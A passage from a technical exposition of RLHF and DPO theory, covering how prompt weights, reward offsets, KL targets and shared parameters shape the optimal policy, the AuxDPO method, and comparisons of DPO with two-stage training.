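Even for a tabular policy, the weights affect how quickly the policy improves on each prompt. In the usual setup, each prompt has its own parameters, and $\rho(x)$ multiplies the gradient that adjusts them. With plain gradient ascent in small steps, the policy takes 50 times as long to reach a given point on a prompt with weight 0.01 as it would if the weight were 0.5. If training ends early, the policy may be close to $\pi^*$ on frequent prompts but still very close to the reference policy on rare ones.

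### Prompts with zero weight

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) assumes that $\rho(x) > 0$ for every prompt. But in a finite preference dataset, $\rho(x) = 0$ for almost every possible prompt, so a policy's behaviour on those prompts does not affect $J$.

The support assistant with 200 approved questions could follow either of two policies. Both use $\pi^*$ on the 200 questions, but on everything else one answers as the reference policy would and the other answers with the word "no". Both have the highest possible $J$ over the list. The KL penalty doesn't separate them either, because it is computed only on the training prompts. The objective itself requires the model to stay close to its starting point only on prompts with positive weight, though the penalty is often described without that restriction.

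*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) includes a short proof that, for a tabular policy, the objective on one prompt has zero gradient with respect to the parameters of any other prompt. Training such a policy on 200 questions would therefore leave its answers to a 201st unchanged, even if that question were only a rewording of one of the 200.

Fine-tuned language models do change their answers to new prompts, as a later section shows. Since $J$ doesn't specify those answers, the changes must come from how the model is built and trained. The model processes all prompts with the same parameters, so an update that improves one answer also changes its answers to other prompts. How far an update spreads depends on the initialization, because pretraining has already determined which prompts the model treats alike.

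The optimizer matters too, because many parameter settings can score equally well on the dataset, and the optimizer affects which one training reaches. Lambert describes a hypothesis called RL's razor, from a 2026 paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal. It holds that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on the model's own samples tends to find one close to the original model in KL divergence. If so, the model would tend to stay near its starting point even without a KL penalty. However, the paper measures this closeness on the new task's prompts, so it doesn't directly show how much answers to other prompts change.

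Developers can also add a term to the objective that depends on other text. Lambert's *Regularization* gives the example of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues also rewarded that policy for assigning high probability to pretraining documents, because RLHF had lowered the model's scores on public language benchmarks. With this term, two policies that agree on every PPO prompt can have different objective values if one is worse at predicting pretraining documents.

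### The prompt offset and the meaning of an average reward

So far we have taken the reward as given, but comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine an offset $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward $r(x,y)$ multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the best policy doesn't change. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards that differ by such an offset equivalent, because they imply the same preferences and the same best policy.

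The effect on $J$ is equally simple. A policy's probabilities for a prompt add up to 1, so the offset adds exactly $f(x)$ to its score there, and

$$J_{r+f}(\pi) = J_r(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,f(x).$$

Every policy gains the same amount, whether or not it is tabular and no matter how well it answers, so the ranking of policies under a given $\rho$ does not change.

Comparing average rewards across different sets of prompts is unreliable. Suppose a policy's answers have an average reward of 3 on coding prompts and 1 on story prompts. If the share of coding prompts rises from 50% to 80%, the average reward rises from 2 to 2.6 even though the answers haven't changed. The averages also don't show that the policy is better at code than at stories, because subtracting 2 from every coding reward would remove the difference without changing any predicted preference.

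It is better to compare gains over the reference policy on the same prompts, because subtracting the reference's expected reward from the policy's cancels $f(x)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these gains also have a common unit, since a reward difference of 1 implies the same odds of winning on every prompt.

DPO fixes the offset by convention. Its implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that each group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of this form. This form corresponds to the offset $f(x) = -\beta\log Z(x)$, which makes the best possible KL-regularized score zero on every prompt. For example, suppose two responses have rewards that differ by 2, the reference gives each a probability of one half, and $\beta = 1$. The implicit rewards of the best policy are then 0.57 and −1.43, whether the original rewards were 2 and 0 or 102 and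 100. The level of DPO's implicit reward therefore does not indicate whether people like the available answers to a prompt.

Annotators could supply the missing information by comparing responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't limit comparisons to a single prompt. It proposes cross-prompt comparisons to improve label quality. Under its assumptions, responses to different prompts differ more in reward on average than responses to the same prompt, so annotators should order them correctly more often. Such comparisons would also reveal offsets. If an annotator compares an answer to a cooking question with an answer to a legal one, the predicted odds depend on the difference between the two prompts' offsets. Enough of these comparisons would leave only one overall constant undetermined.

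The meaning of the resulting level is less clear, because annotators might reward an answer for responding to an easier or more pleasant question. The standard DPO loss also couldn't use these pairs, because the two prompts have different values of $Z(x)$, which no longer cancel.

An offset can also affect training through a common preprocessing step. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 over prompts from the dataset and responses from the reference model. Shifting the mean doesn't change the best policy, but dividing the reward by its standard deviation has the same effect on that policy as multiplying $\beta$ by the standard deviation, which depends partly on how the average reward varies between prompts.

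Suppose two equally weighted prompts have two responses each, the reference policy gives every response a probability of one half, and $\beta = 1$. The rewards are 1 and −1 on the first prompt and both 0 on the second. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, 0.71, widens the first prompt's gap from 2 to 2.83, and the best policy gives the better response there a probability of 0.94. If the reward model adds 3 to both rewards on the second prompt, the standard deviation rises to 1.66, the first prompt's gap shrinks to 1.21, and the probability falls to 0.77. Changing the prompts' weights would also alter the standard deviation. Either change alters the rescaled reward, so the invariance result, which holds for a given reward, no longer applies.

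### A target for the average KL divergence

The other condition was a fixed $\beta$. Some developers instead decide how far the policy may move on average and let that determine $\beta$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) states the goal of alignment in this form:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x\rho(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\le\delta.$$

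When the limit binds, the solution is again $\pi^*$, with a single $\beta$ for all prompts. A prompt's weight multiplies both its reward and its KL divergence, so it cancels out of the best response probabilities for any given $\beta$. But $\beta$ must make the weighted average KL divergence equal $\delta$, so changing the weights can change $\beta$ and therefore the best policy on every prompt.

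Ziegler and colleagues had a practical reason for using a target. Training runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training. At each step $t$ they measured how far the current divergence $k_t$ was above or below its target $k^*$, as a fraction of the target, and capped this fraction at 20% in either direction:

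$$e_t = \min\big(0.2,\ \max(-0.2,\ k_t/k^* - 1)\big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + 0.1\,\beta_t\,e_t.$$

When the policy is too far from the reference, $e_t$ is positive and $\beta$ rises; when it is too close, $\beta$ falls. The cap limits each change to 2%. The target was 10 nats for a task that rewarded cheerful continuations of a story and 6 nats for one that rewarded vivid description. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms.

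To see how the prompt weights matter, consider two prompts with two responses each and a reference policy that gives every response a probability of one half. The rewards differ by 2 on the first prompt and by 0 on the second. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the better response on the first prompt a probability of $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, for a KL divergence of 0.328. On the second prompt, the best policy is the same as the reference, so the divergence is zero. With equal weights, the average divergence is 0.164, which will be the target.

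If we reduce the first prompt's weight to 0.25, the average KL divergence at $\beta = 1$ is 0.082, half the target, so the controller starts to lower $\beta$. To bring the average back to 0.164, the divergence on the first prompt has to double to 0.656. This requires $\beta \approx 0.39$, which the controller takes at least 47 updates to reach. The probability of the better response then rises to 0.994.

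| Weight of first prompt | KL on first prompt | $\beta$ that meets the target | Probability of better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.164 | 1.59 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.328 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.656 | 0.39 | 0.994 |

So the best policy moves furthest on the first prompt when that prompt has the least weight. The second prompt uses none of the allowance, so giving it more weight leaves more for the first. Adding many prompts on which the policy can't raise its reward would likewise loosen the penalty on all the others. If the reward model is unreliable on those other prompts, the policy has more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

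In this example, no $\beta$ meets the target of 0.164 once the first prompt's weight falls below about 0.236. The divergence on that prompt can't exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, its value when the better response is certain, so the average stays below the target and the controller would keep lowering $\beta$ towards zero.

Giving each prompt its own limit removes the dependence on $\rho$. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) uses this setup for methods that choose among a fixed model's samples instead of retraining it. Each prompt then has its own $\beta$, determined only by its reward and reference probabilities. With a limit of 0.164 on every prompt, the better response on the first prompt would have a probability of 0.78 whatever the weights, as in the table's first row. However, the second prompt's unused allowance can't be moved to a prompt where it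 would raise the reward.

Adaptive control of $\beta$ has become less common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) described it as frequent, but Lambert reports that developers now use a small constant $\beta$ or, in many recipes for training reasoning models with automatically checked answers, no KL term. He notes that TRL, a popular training library, has deleted its adaptive controller, although OpenDILab's *lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* still implements the method of Ziegler and colleagues. With $\beta = 0$ the formula for $\pi^*$ no longer applies, but a tabular policy could still handle each prompt separately by giving all the probability to responses with the highest reward. A constant $\beta$ restores the invariance only if developers keep the same value when the prompts change. If they tune $\beta$ on each new dataset to get an acceptable average KL divergence, its value again depends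 on the prompt weights, as it does with an adaptive controller.

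## How do prompt weights change the best policy when prompts share parameters?

Suppose a support assistant can respond to a request by asking a clarifying question or answering straight away. On a vague request, asking has reward 2 and answering has reward 0. On a clear request, asking has reward 0 and answering has reward 1. The reward gap (asking minus answering) is therefore +2 on the vague request and −1 on the clear one. The reference policy does each half the time, and $\beta = 1$.

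A tabular policy would ask with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ on the vague request and $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$ on the clear one, whatever the prompt weights. Now suppose the policy has only one parameter and must ask with the same probability $p$ on both. No language model is this constrained, but the example isolates what happens when an update that helps on one prompt hurts on another.

### One probability for two prompts

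Because the policy behaves identically on both requests, its KL divergence is also the same on both. The weights then affect $J$ only through the rewards. Let $\bar g$ be the weighted mean of the two gaps. Up to a constant that doesn't depend on $p$,

$$J(p) = \bar g\,p - \beta\big[p\log 2p + (1-p)\log 2(1-p)\big],$$

and the maximum is at $p = \sigma(\bar g/\beta)$. With equal weights $\bar g = 0.5$, so the best policy asks with probability 0.622. If the vague request has 36 rows in a preference dataset, the clear one has 6, and the developers count rows, the weights are 6/7 and 1/7. Then $\bar g = 1.57$ and the best probability is 0.828.

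Training with the wrong weights can produce a policy worse than the reference policy. When the two requests count equally, the reference policy has $J = 0.75$ and the best policy with a single $p$ has 0.781. The policy trained on the rows, which asks with probability 0.828, has 0.680. Using a single $p$ for both requests lowers $J$ more than the wrong weights do, since a tabular policy would have reached 1.027.

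As the previous section showed, the best policy has the smallest weighted average of the divergences $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The policy class is the set of policies that the model's parameters can express. If it contains no policy that makes every divergence zero, the weights determine which prompts the best policy fits well. The weights matter when prompts share parameters but need different values for them. If both gaps had been +2, a single parameter could fit both prompts, and the assistant would ask with probability 0.881 under any weights.

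A prompt can change the best shared parameters even if its two responses have the same reward. If this were true of the clear request, its gap would be 0, and with equal weights the best $p$ would fall from 0.881 to $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. Moving away from the reference policy would not increase the reward on the clear request, but the divergence there would still be penalized. By contrast, when a tabular policy was trained with a target for the average KL divergence, adding such prompts weakened the penalty on the others.

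### Why DPO reaches a different compromise

Given unlimited comparisons, annotators prefer asking 88.1% of the time on the vague request and 26.9% on the clear one. With a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$, the preference probability that DPO derives from the policy is $p$, so DPO sets $p$ to the weighted mean of the two percentages.

| Weights (vague, clear) | $p$ that maximizes $J$ | $p$ that minimizes the DPO loss |
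|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0.622 | 0.575 |
| 6/7, 1/7 | 0.828 | 0.793 |

The methods disagree even with equal weights, because $J$ averages the gaps and then applies $\sigma$, while DPO applies $\sigma$ first and then averages. The order matters because $\sigma$ flattens out as gaps grow. A gap of 2 is twice as large as a gap of −1, but it moves the win rate only 1.65 times as far from one half. If the gap on the vague request were 10 instead of 2, the best $p$ for $J$ would rise to 0.989, because the wrong response to that request would now lose much more reward. DPO's $p$ would rise only to 0.634, because annotators already choose one response 88% of the time, and the larger gap can only raise that to nearly 100%.

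*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) finds the same contrast in the gradients. The gradient of $J$ depends on the error in the reward gap between two responses from the current policy, while the gradient of the DPO loss depends on the error in the win probability between two responses from the dataset.

Changing $\beta$ doesn't remove the disagreement. With equal weights, the log odds of asking are $0.5/\beta$ at the maximum of $J$ and $0.30/\beta$ under DPO, so changing $\beta$ scales both by the same factor. The methods almost agree when the gaps are small, because $\sigma$ is nearly linear around zero. With gaps of 0.2 and −0.1, the two log odds at $\beta = 1$ are 0.0500 and 0.0497.

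### The best policy near the reference

Gopalan and colleagues extend the analysis to policies with any number of parameters, provided $\beta$ is large enough to keep the best policy close to the reference. Let $\theta$ be the vector of $d$ parameters and $\theta_0$ its value for the reference policy. The derivation replaces the expected reward by a straight line in $\theta$ and the KL divergence by a parabola:

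$$J(\theta) \approx \text{constant} + (\theta-\theta_0)^\top A_\rho r^* - \frac{\beta}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F_\rho\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Here $r^*$ lists the true rewards of all prompt–response pairs. The matrix $A_\rho$ has one column for each pair, equal to $\rho(x)\,\nabla\pi_{\theta_0}(y|x)$, which describes how each parameter would change that response's probability, times the prompt's weight. The product $A_\rho r^*$ is thus the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. The matrix

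$$F_\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y|x)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y|x)^\top\big]$$

is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the average KL divergence grows in each direction. Setting the derivative of the approximation to zero gives

$$\theta^* = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,F_\rho^{\dagger}A_\rho r^*.$$

The symbol $\dagger$ denotes a pseudo-inverse, which acts as an ordinary inverse but leaves $\theta$ unchanged in directions that don't affect the policy on the training prompts. In their conference slides, Gopalan and colleagues describe the result as a natural policy gradient step, which follows the reward gradient but measures distance by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters.

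So $\rho$ affects both the expected reward and the KL penalty. If every prompt has its own parameters, both matrices split into one block per prompt. $\rho(x)$ multiplies the block for prompt $x$ in each matrix, so it cancels, which recovers the earlier result for tabular policies. With shared parameters, contributions from different prompts are added together before the inversion, so the weights generally don't cancel.

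In the assistant example, $\theta$ is the log odds of asking. It affects the policy identically on both requests, so $F_\rho = 1/4$ for any weights, and $A_\rho r^* = \bar g/4$. The formula gives $\theta^* = \bar g/\beta$, which is exact here.

The weights also change $F_\rho$ if one prompt is more sensitive to $\theta$ than the other. Suppose the log odds are $\theta$ on the vague request and $3\theta$ on the clear one, with $\beta = 10$. Equal weights give $A_\rho r^* = -0.125$ and $F_\rho = 1.25$, so $\theta^* = -0.01$. Weights of 6/7 on the vague request and 1/7 on the clear one give $A_\rho r^* = 0.321$ and $F_\rho = 0.536$, so $\theta^* = 0.06$. Changing the weights alone therefore switches training from making the assistant ask less often to making it ask more often.

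The formula for $\theta^*$ has the same form as weighted least squares, which fits a line to points that count unequally. Here the true rewards are the values being fitted, the gradients $\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y|x)$ are the explanatory variables, and each response has weight $\rho(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. If the gradients can reproduce the rewards exactly, apart from each prompt's offset, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the weights determine how the error is distributed across prompts and responses.

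Gopalan and colleagues prove that the approximation's error goes to zero as $\beta$ grows. Developers often use a small $\beta$, so the formula is more useful for explaining how prompt weights affect the best policy than for predicting the policy that training produces.

### Pair counts in DPO

DPO has no separate $\rho$, so Gopalan and colleagues ask what takes its place. The implicit rewards $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of all the policies in the class form a curved surface with at most $d$ dimensions, inside the much larger space of all possible rewards. They call DPO a projection of the true reward onto that surface:

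$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r\,\in\,\text{surface}}\ \sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}(y\succ y'|x)\,\big\|\,P_r(y\succ y'|x)\big).$$

Here $P_r(y\succ y'|x)$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that $y$ beats $y'$ if the reward is $r$, and $n(x,y,y')$ is the number of times the dataset compares the two. The counts don't matter if the true reward lies on the surface. Otherwise DPO is misspecified, meaning no available policy fits the true reward everywhere, and the counts determine which point on the surface is nearest.

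The paper's main example has a single prompt and three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy gives the responses probabilities in proportion to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the probability of the first lowers that of the second. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, which gives each response probability one third and an average reward of 1. The second response has the highest reward, so $\theta$ should be negative.

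Comparisons between the first and third responses push $\theta$ up, whereas the other two kinds of comparison push it down. The first response is truly better than the third, and the policy can raise its probability relative to the third's only by raising $\theta$. Given 50 comparisons of the first with the third and 5 of each other kind, DPO raises $\theta$ to 0.40.

| Comparisons (1 with 2, 2 with 3, 1 with 3) | $\theta$ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Average reward |
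|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |

The labels in both datasets follow the true preferences exactly, and the reference gives every response substantial probability, so neither label noise nor poor coverage explains the failure. The unbalanced counts make the best response the least likely one. Two variants of DPO also fail when trained with the same unbalanced counts, though less badly, with an average reward of 0.969: IPO, which uses a different loss, and DPOP, which also penalizes lowering the probability of winning responses.

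Giving every prompt equal weight wouldn't help in the example, because it has only one prompt. Dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs doesn't change the proportions between kinds of pair. So for DPO, which responses are compared within a prompt can matter as much as which prompts are chosen.

A two-stage method that has learned the true reward can't fail in this way. The reference policy belongs to the policy class and has zero KL penalty, so the policy with the highest $J$ must have an average reward at least as high as the reference's. This guarantee covers only the average over the training prompts. The assistant that asks with probability 0.828 gets a lower reward on the clear request than the reference does. If 90% of requests in deployment were clear, its average reward would be 0.32, compared with 0.55 for the reference.

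### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, based on the observation that the true reward enters the formula for $\theta^*$ only through $A_\rho r^*$. The best policy therefore stays the same if we add to the reward any vector $\delta$ with $A_\rho\delta = 0$, which we call neutral. Near the reference, the true reward is the sum of a reward that the policy can express and a neutral vector. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the rewards $(1, 2, 0)$ are the sum of $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which corresponds to $\theta = -0.5$, and $(1.5, 1.5, 0)$, which is neutral.

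DPO has to explain all the comparisons with the expressible part alone. AuxDPO adds two free numbers to each row of the dataset, one for the winner and one for the loser, and changes the loss on that row to

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) + \delta_w\big] - \big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta_l\big]\Big),$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the policy's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

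A penalty keeps the free numbers close to neutral, since without it they could fit every preference while the policy stayed unchanged. With both the unbalanced and the balanced counts, AuxDPO reached $\theta = -0.50$, the value from the local formula, and an average reward of 1.20. At $\beta = 1$ the exact maximum of $J$ is near $\theta = -1.0$, so AuxDPO removes the dependence on counts here but stops about halfway to the best policy.

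The correction targets the best policy for a given $\rho$, so prompt weights still affect the result. The practical version computes the penalty as an average over the rows, which makes $\rho$ the pair-weighted distribution. For the assistant with 36 rows for one request and 6 for the other, an idealized AuxDPO would target 0.828, even if the developer wanted the two requests to count equally.

Gopalan and colleagues used two benchmarks in their experiments with language models. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, which they turned into pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with preferred and rejected responses. For the in-domain tests, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and evaluated on the remaining 20%. For the out-of-domain tests, they trained on UltraFeedback and evaluated on the benchmark. A model was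 correct on a pair if it gave the preferred response the higher score. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model before training.

| Model and benchmark | DPO, in-domain | AuxDPO, in-domain | DPO, out-of-domain | AuxDPO, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
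| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO did better than DPO in all twelve comparisons, with gains of 6 to 11 points in-domain and 6 to 29 points out-of-domain. IPO beat AuxDPO once, scoring 14.6 against 12.5 for Llama 3.2 1B on out-of-domain MMLU-Pro.

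A second test had Llama 3.1 8B generate its answers to MMLU-Pro. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO, while in-domain training raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. Although DPO on UltraFeedback slightly raised average accuracy, it lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 32.6% in history and from 27.3% to 23.6% in law. Accuracy in engineering rose from 10.2% to 17.8%. AuxDPO improved on the starting model in all ten subjects that the paper lists.

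We would expect uneven results like these if prompts compete for shared parameters, but the experiments don't establish that cause. Gopalan and colleagues did not vary the counts or the prompt weights for a language model, or run a two-stage method for comparison. The in-domain test on RewardBench 2 also has only about 370 prompts.

### Limits on the reward model

The argument so far assumes that a two-stage method knows the true reward, but in practice a reward model has to learn it. Suppose the assistant's reward model, like its policy, can't distinguish the vague request from the clear one. When fitted to unlimited comparisons with equal weights, it learns a gap of 0.30 on both, the value that implies a 57.5% win rate. The policy that maximizes $J$ under this reward asks with probability 0.575, the same as under DPO. Because the learned gap is the same on every prompt, the weights in policy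 training make no difference, and the prompts influence the policy only through the effect of $\rho_{\text{label}}$ on the reward model.

Shi and colleagues work out the general pattern, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization. They compare the methods by the value of $J$ under the true reward.

| | Reward model can fit the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
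| **Policy class doesn't** | Two-stage at least as good | Either can win; equal if both classes express the same rewards |

The paper shows that the differences can be real with an example of three responses, whose rewards are $r$, $r$ and 0. The policy class is similar to the one above, in that the third response's log-probability must lie halfway between those of the other two. The reference is uniform. The comparisons of the first two responses with the third push the parameter equally in opposite directions, so DPO stays at the reference however bad the third response is. A two-stage method can suppress the third response by favouring either of the others. With $r = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best available policy gives the third response a probability of 2.7%, while DPO leaves it at 33%. Once $\beta$ exceeds $r/3$, the KL penalty outweighs the gain and both methods stay at the reference.

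DPO does better than two-stage training when the same restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy. The reward model gives all three responses the same reward, so two-stage training returns the reference policy, while DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the best policy. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the current policy's own responses, doesn't always fix DPO's failure when only the policy is restricted. It can outperform both other methods when the policy and the reward model share the same restrictions.

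These theorems use the same fixed $\rho$ for labelling and policy training, so they don't directly compare different prompt weights. They do help identify when the weights matter. A limited policy class makes $\rho_{\text{train}}$ matter in two-stage training, and a limited reward model makes $\rho_{\text{label}}$ matter. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* also concludes that DPO and RLHF agree only under certain conditions, and adds explicit constraints to both to restore agreement.

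Shi and colleagues tested the pattern on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, using a dataset of safety preferences and an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, but did worse when only the reward model was limited or when both were. They attribute the result with both limited to a particularly weak reward model. The results fit the theory, although freezing layers doesn't prove that the remaining parameters can't express the best policy.

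### Are large models flexible enough for weights not to matter?

A model with billions of parameters can easily distinguish a vague request from a clear one, so it might treat prompts almost separately, and their weights would then hardly matter.

Large models plausibly have enough parameters to fit the reward of each response in a dataset separately. Gopalan and colleagues call language models misspecified because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, but $J$ includes only the prompts in the dataset. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters, and the version of UltraFeedback in their experiments has about 340,000 rows, or 680,000 responses. Unless many of the responses' gradients are linearly dependent, the model can fit every reward, and the prompt weights drop out of the formula for $\theta^*$.

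The same count raises a doubt about why AuxDPO helps. If the gradients are independent, zero is the only exactly neutral choice for the free numbers, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The version for large models enforces neutrality only approximately and within each batch, and it includes a term that keeps the free numbers away from zero. Its gains on fully trained models may therefore come partly from something other than the theory's mechanism, such as a looser fit to individual labels.

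However, finite training may not reach the best policy that a model can express. Suppose the assistant's log odds on each request are the sum of a shared parameter and one specific to that request. This policy can match both separate optima, 0.881 and 0.269, so the weights don't affect which policy is best. If the specific parameters learn at a tenth of the rate of the shared one and the weights are equal, then near the reference the part of the error common to both requests shrinks 21 times as fast as the part that differs. Training with small gradient steps therefore brings both probabilities close to 0.62 before separating them. With weights of 6/7 and 1/7, it first brings both close to 0.83. A developer who stops before they separate gets roughly the same compromise as with the one-parameter policy, which depends on the weights.

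Preference training usually stops early. Gopalan and colleagues trained for one pass over the data, and InstructGPT's PPO stage visited each prompt about eight times. Developers also often restrict the model to save memory, training only some of its layers or a small set of added parameters. Gopalan and colleagues tested such restrictions by varying the share of trainable layers from 25% to 100%, and by training only the last layer or a small adapter inside it. Accuracy generally rose with the number of trainable parameters but improved little once 75% of the layers were trainable, and AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO in the most restricted settings. This suggests that training more parameters reduces the problem, though benchmark accuracy is only an indirect measure of how well a policy fits each prompt.

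Limited data can have a similar effect even when the model can express the answer. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward of the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A suitable reward model can learn this with an error proportional to $k\log d/n$ from $n$ comparisons, while the error of DPO's implicit reward can't fall faster than $d/n$. With $k = 10$ and $d = 1000$, DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons, ignoring constants. DPO needs more data because the policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to learn what each first token is likely to lead to, which depends on all the features. The reward model only has to score finished responses. The proof covers only two-token responses and a reward model designed to exploit the reward's simplicity. In the paper's tests on GPT-2 Large with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward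 models also predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

One could measure how much prompt weights matter for a large model by varying the weights while holding the reward, $\beta$ and the set of prompts fixed, then comparing the resulting policies on each prompt as training continues. Differences that faded with longer training would come mainly from incomplete optimization, while differences that persisted would more likely come from the model's limits. Neither Gopalan and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues ran this comparison.

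## How well does a policy tuned on finitely many prompts do on new prompts from the same source?

When developers draw training prompts at random from a larger source, the proportions of each kind of prompt differ from the source's by chance, and some kinds don't come up at all. With shared parameters, the wrong proportions shift the best policy, as the previous section showed. The policy also has to answer the missing kinds using only what it learned on other prompts.

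### Two averages and two gaps

Let $S = \{x_1,\dots,x_n\}$ be $n$ prompts drawn independently from $\rho$, and let $J_x(\pi)$ again be a policy's KL-regularized score on prompt $x$. The population objective is $J$ itself, the average over the source, and the empirical objective averages over the sample instead:

$$J_S(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J_{x_i}(\pi).$$

Training maximizes $J_S$ and produces a policy $\pi_S$. The generalization gap, $J_S(\pi_S) - J(\pi_S)$, is how much the training score overstates the score on new prompts. The suboptimality gap is how far $J(\pi_S)$ falls below the highest $J$ of any policy in the class.

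The two gaps can differ greatly in size. Suppose half the requests in the source are vague, and the support assistant must ask a clarifying question with the same probability $p$ on vague and clear requests. If a sample of 100 prompts contains 60 vague ones, maximizing $J_S$ gives $p = 0.690$, while the best value for the source is 0.622. The policy with $p = 0.690$ scores 0.878 on the sample and 0.771 on the source, so the generalization gap is 0.107. The best possible score on the source is 0.781, so the suboptimality gap is only 0.010.

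Part of the larger gap has little to do with training. Vague requests get higher rewards even under the reference policy, which scores 0.80 on this sample and 0.75 on the source. The trained policy beats the reference by 0.078 on this sample but by only 0.021 on the source.

For this policy, the typical error in the measured score is about $0.43/\sqrt n$, and the average suboptimality gap is about $0.26/n$. At $n = 100$ these are 0.043 and 0.003. The gap shrinks faster because $J$ is flat near its maximum, so a small error in $p$ lowers $J$ by an amount proportional to the square of that error. Finding a nearly optimal policy can therefore take fewer prompts than measuring its score accurately.

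A policy with one parameter is at one extreme, and a tabular policy, which has separate parameters for each prompt, is at the other. The tabular policy learns nothing about prompts outside the sample. Sharing parameters forces compromises between prompts, but it also lets the policy apply what it learns on one prompt to another.

### Directions that no training prompt touches

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyse a policy between these extremes. They assume that the developers know the true reward, so no errors come from a reward model, and that it is linear in $d$ features of the prompt and response: $r(x,y) = \theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$. The policy class has the matching form

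$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)},$$

with $\beta$ set to 1, since dividing the reward by $\beta$ has the same effect. Setting $\theta = \theta^*$ gives the best policy on every prompt at once. Prompts share parameters here but never compete for them, which rules out the compromises of the previous section.

The gradient of the empirical objective has a simple form:

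$$\nabla J_S(\theta) = V_S(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta), \qquad V_S(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x_i)}\big[\phi(x_i,y)\big].$$

The covariance matrix $V_S$ describes how much the features vary among the responses to the same training prompt. If all responses to a prompt have the same value of some feature, that feature only adds a prompt offset to their rewards, so training on the prompt gives no information about the feature's coefficient.

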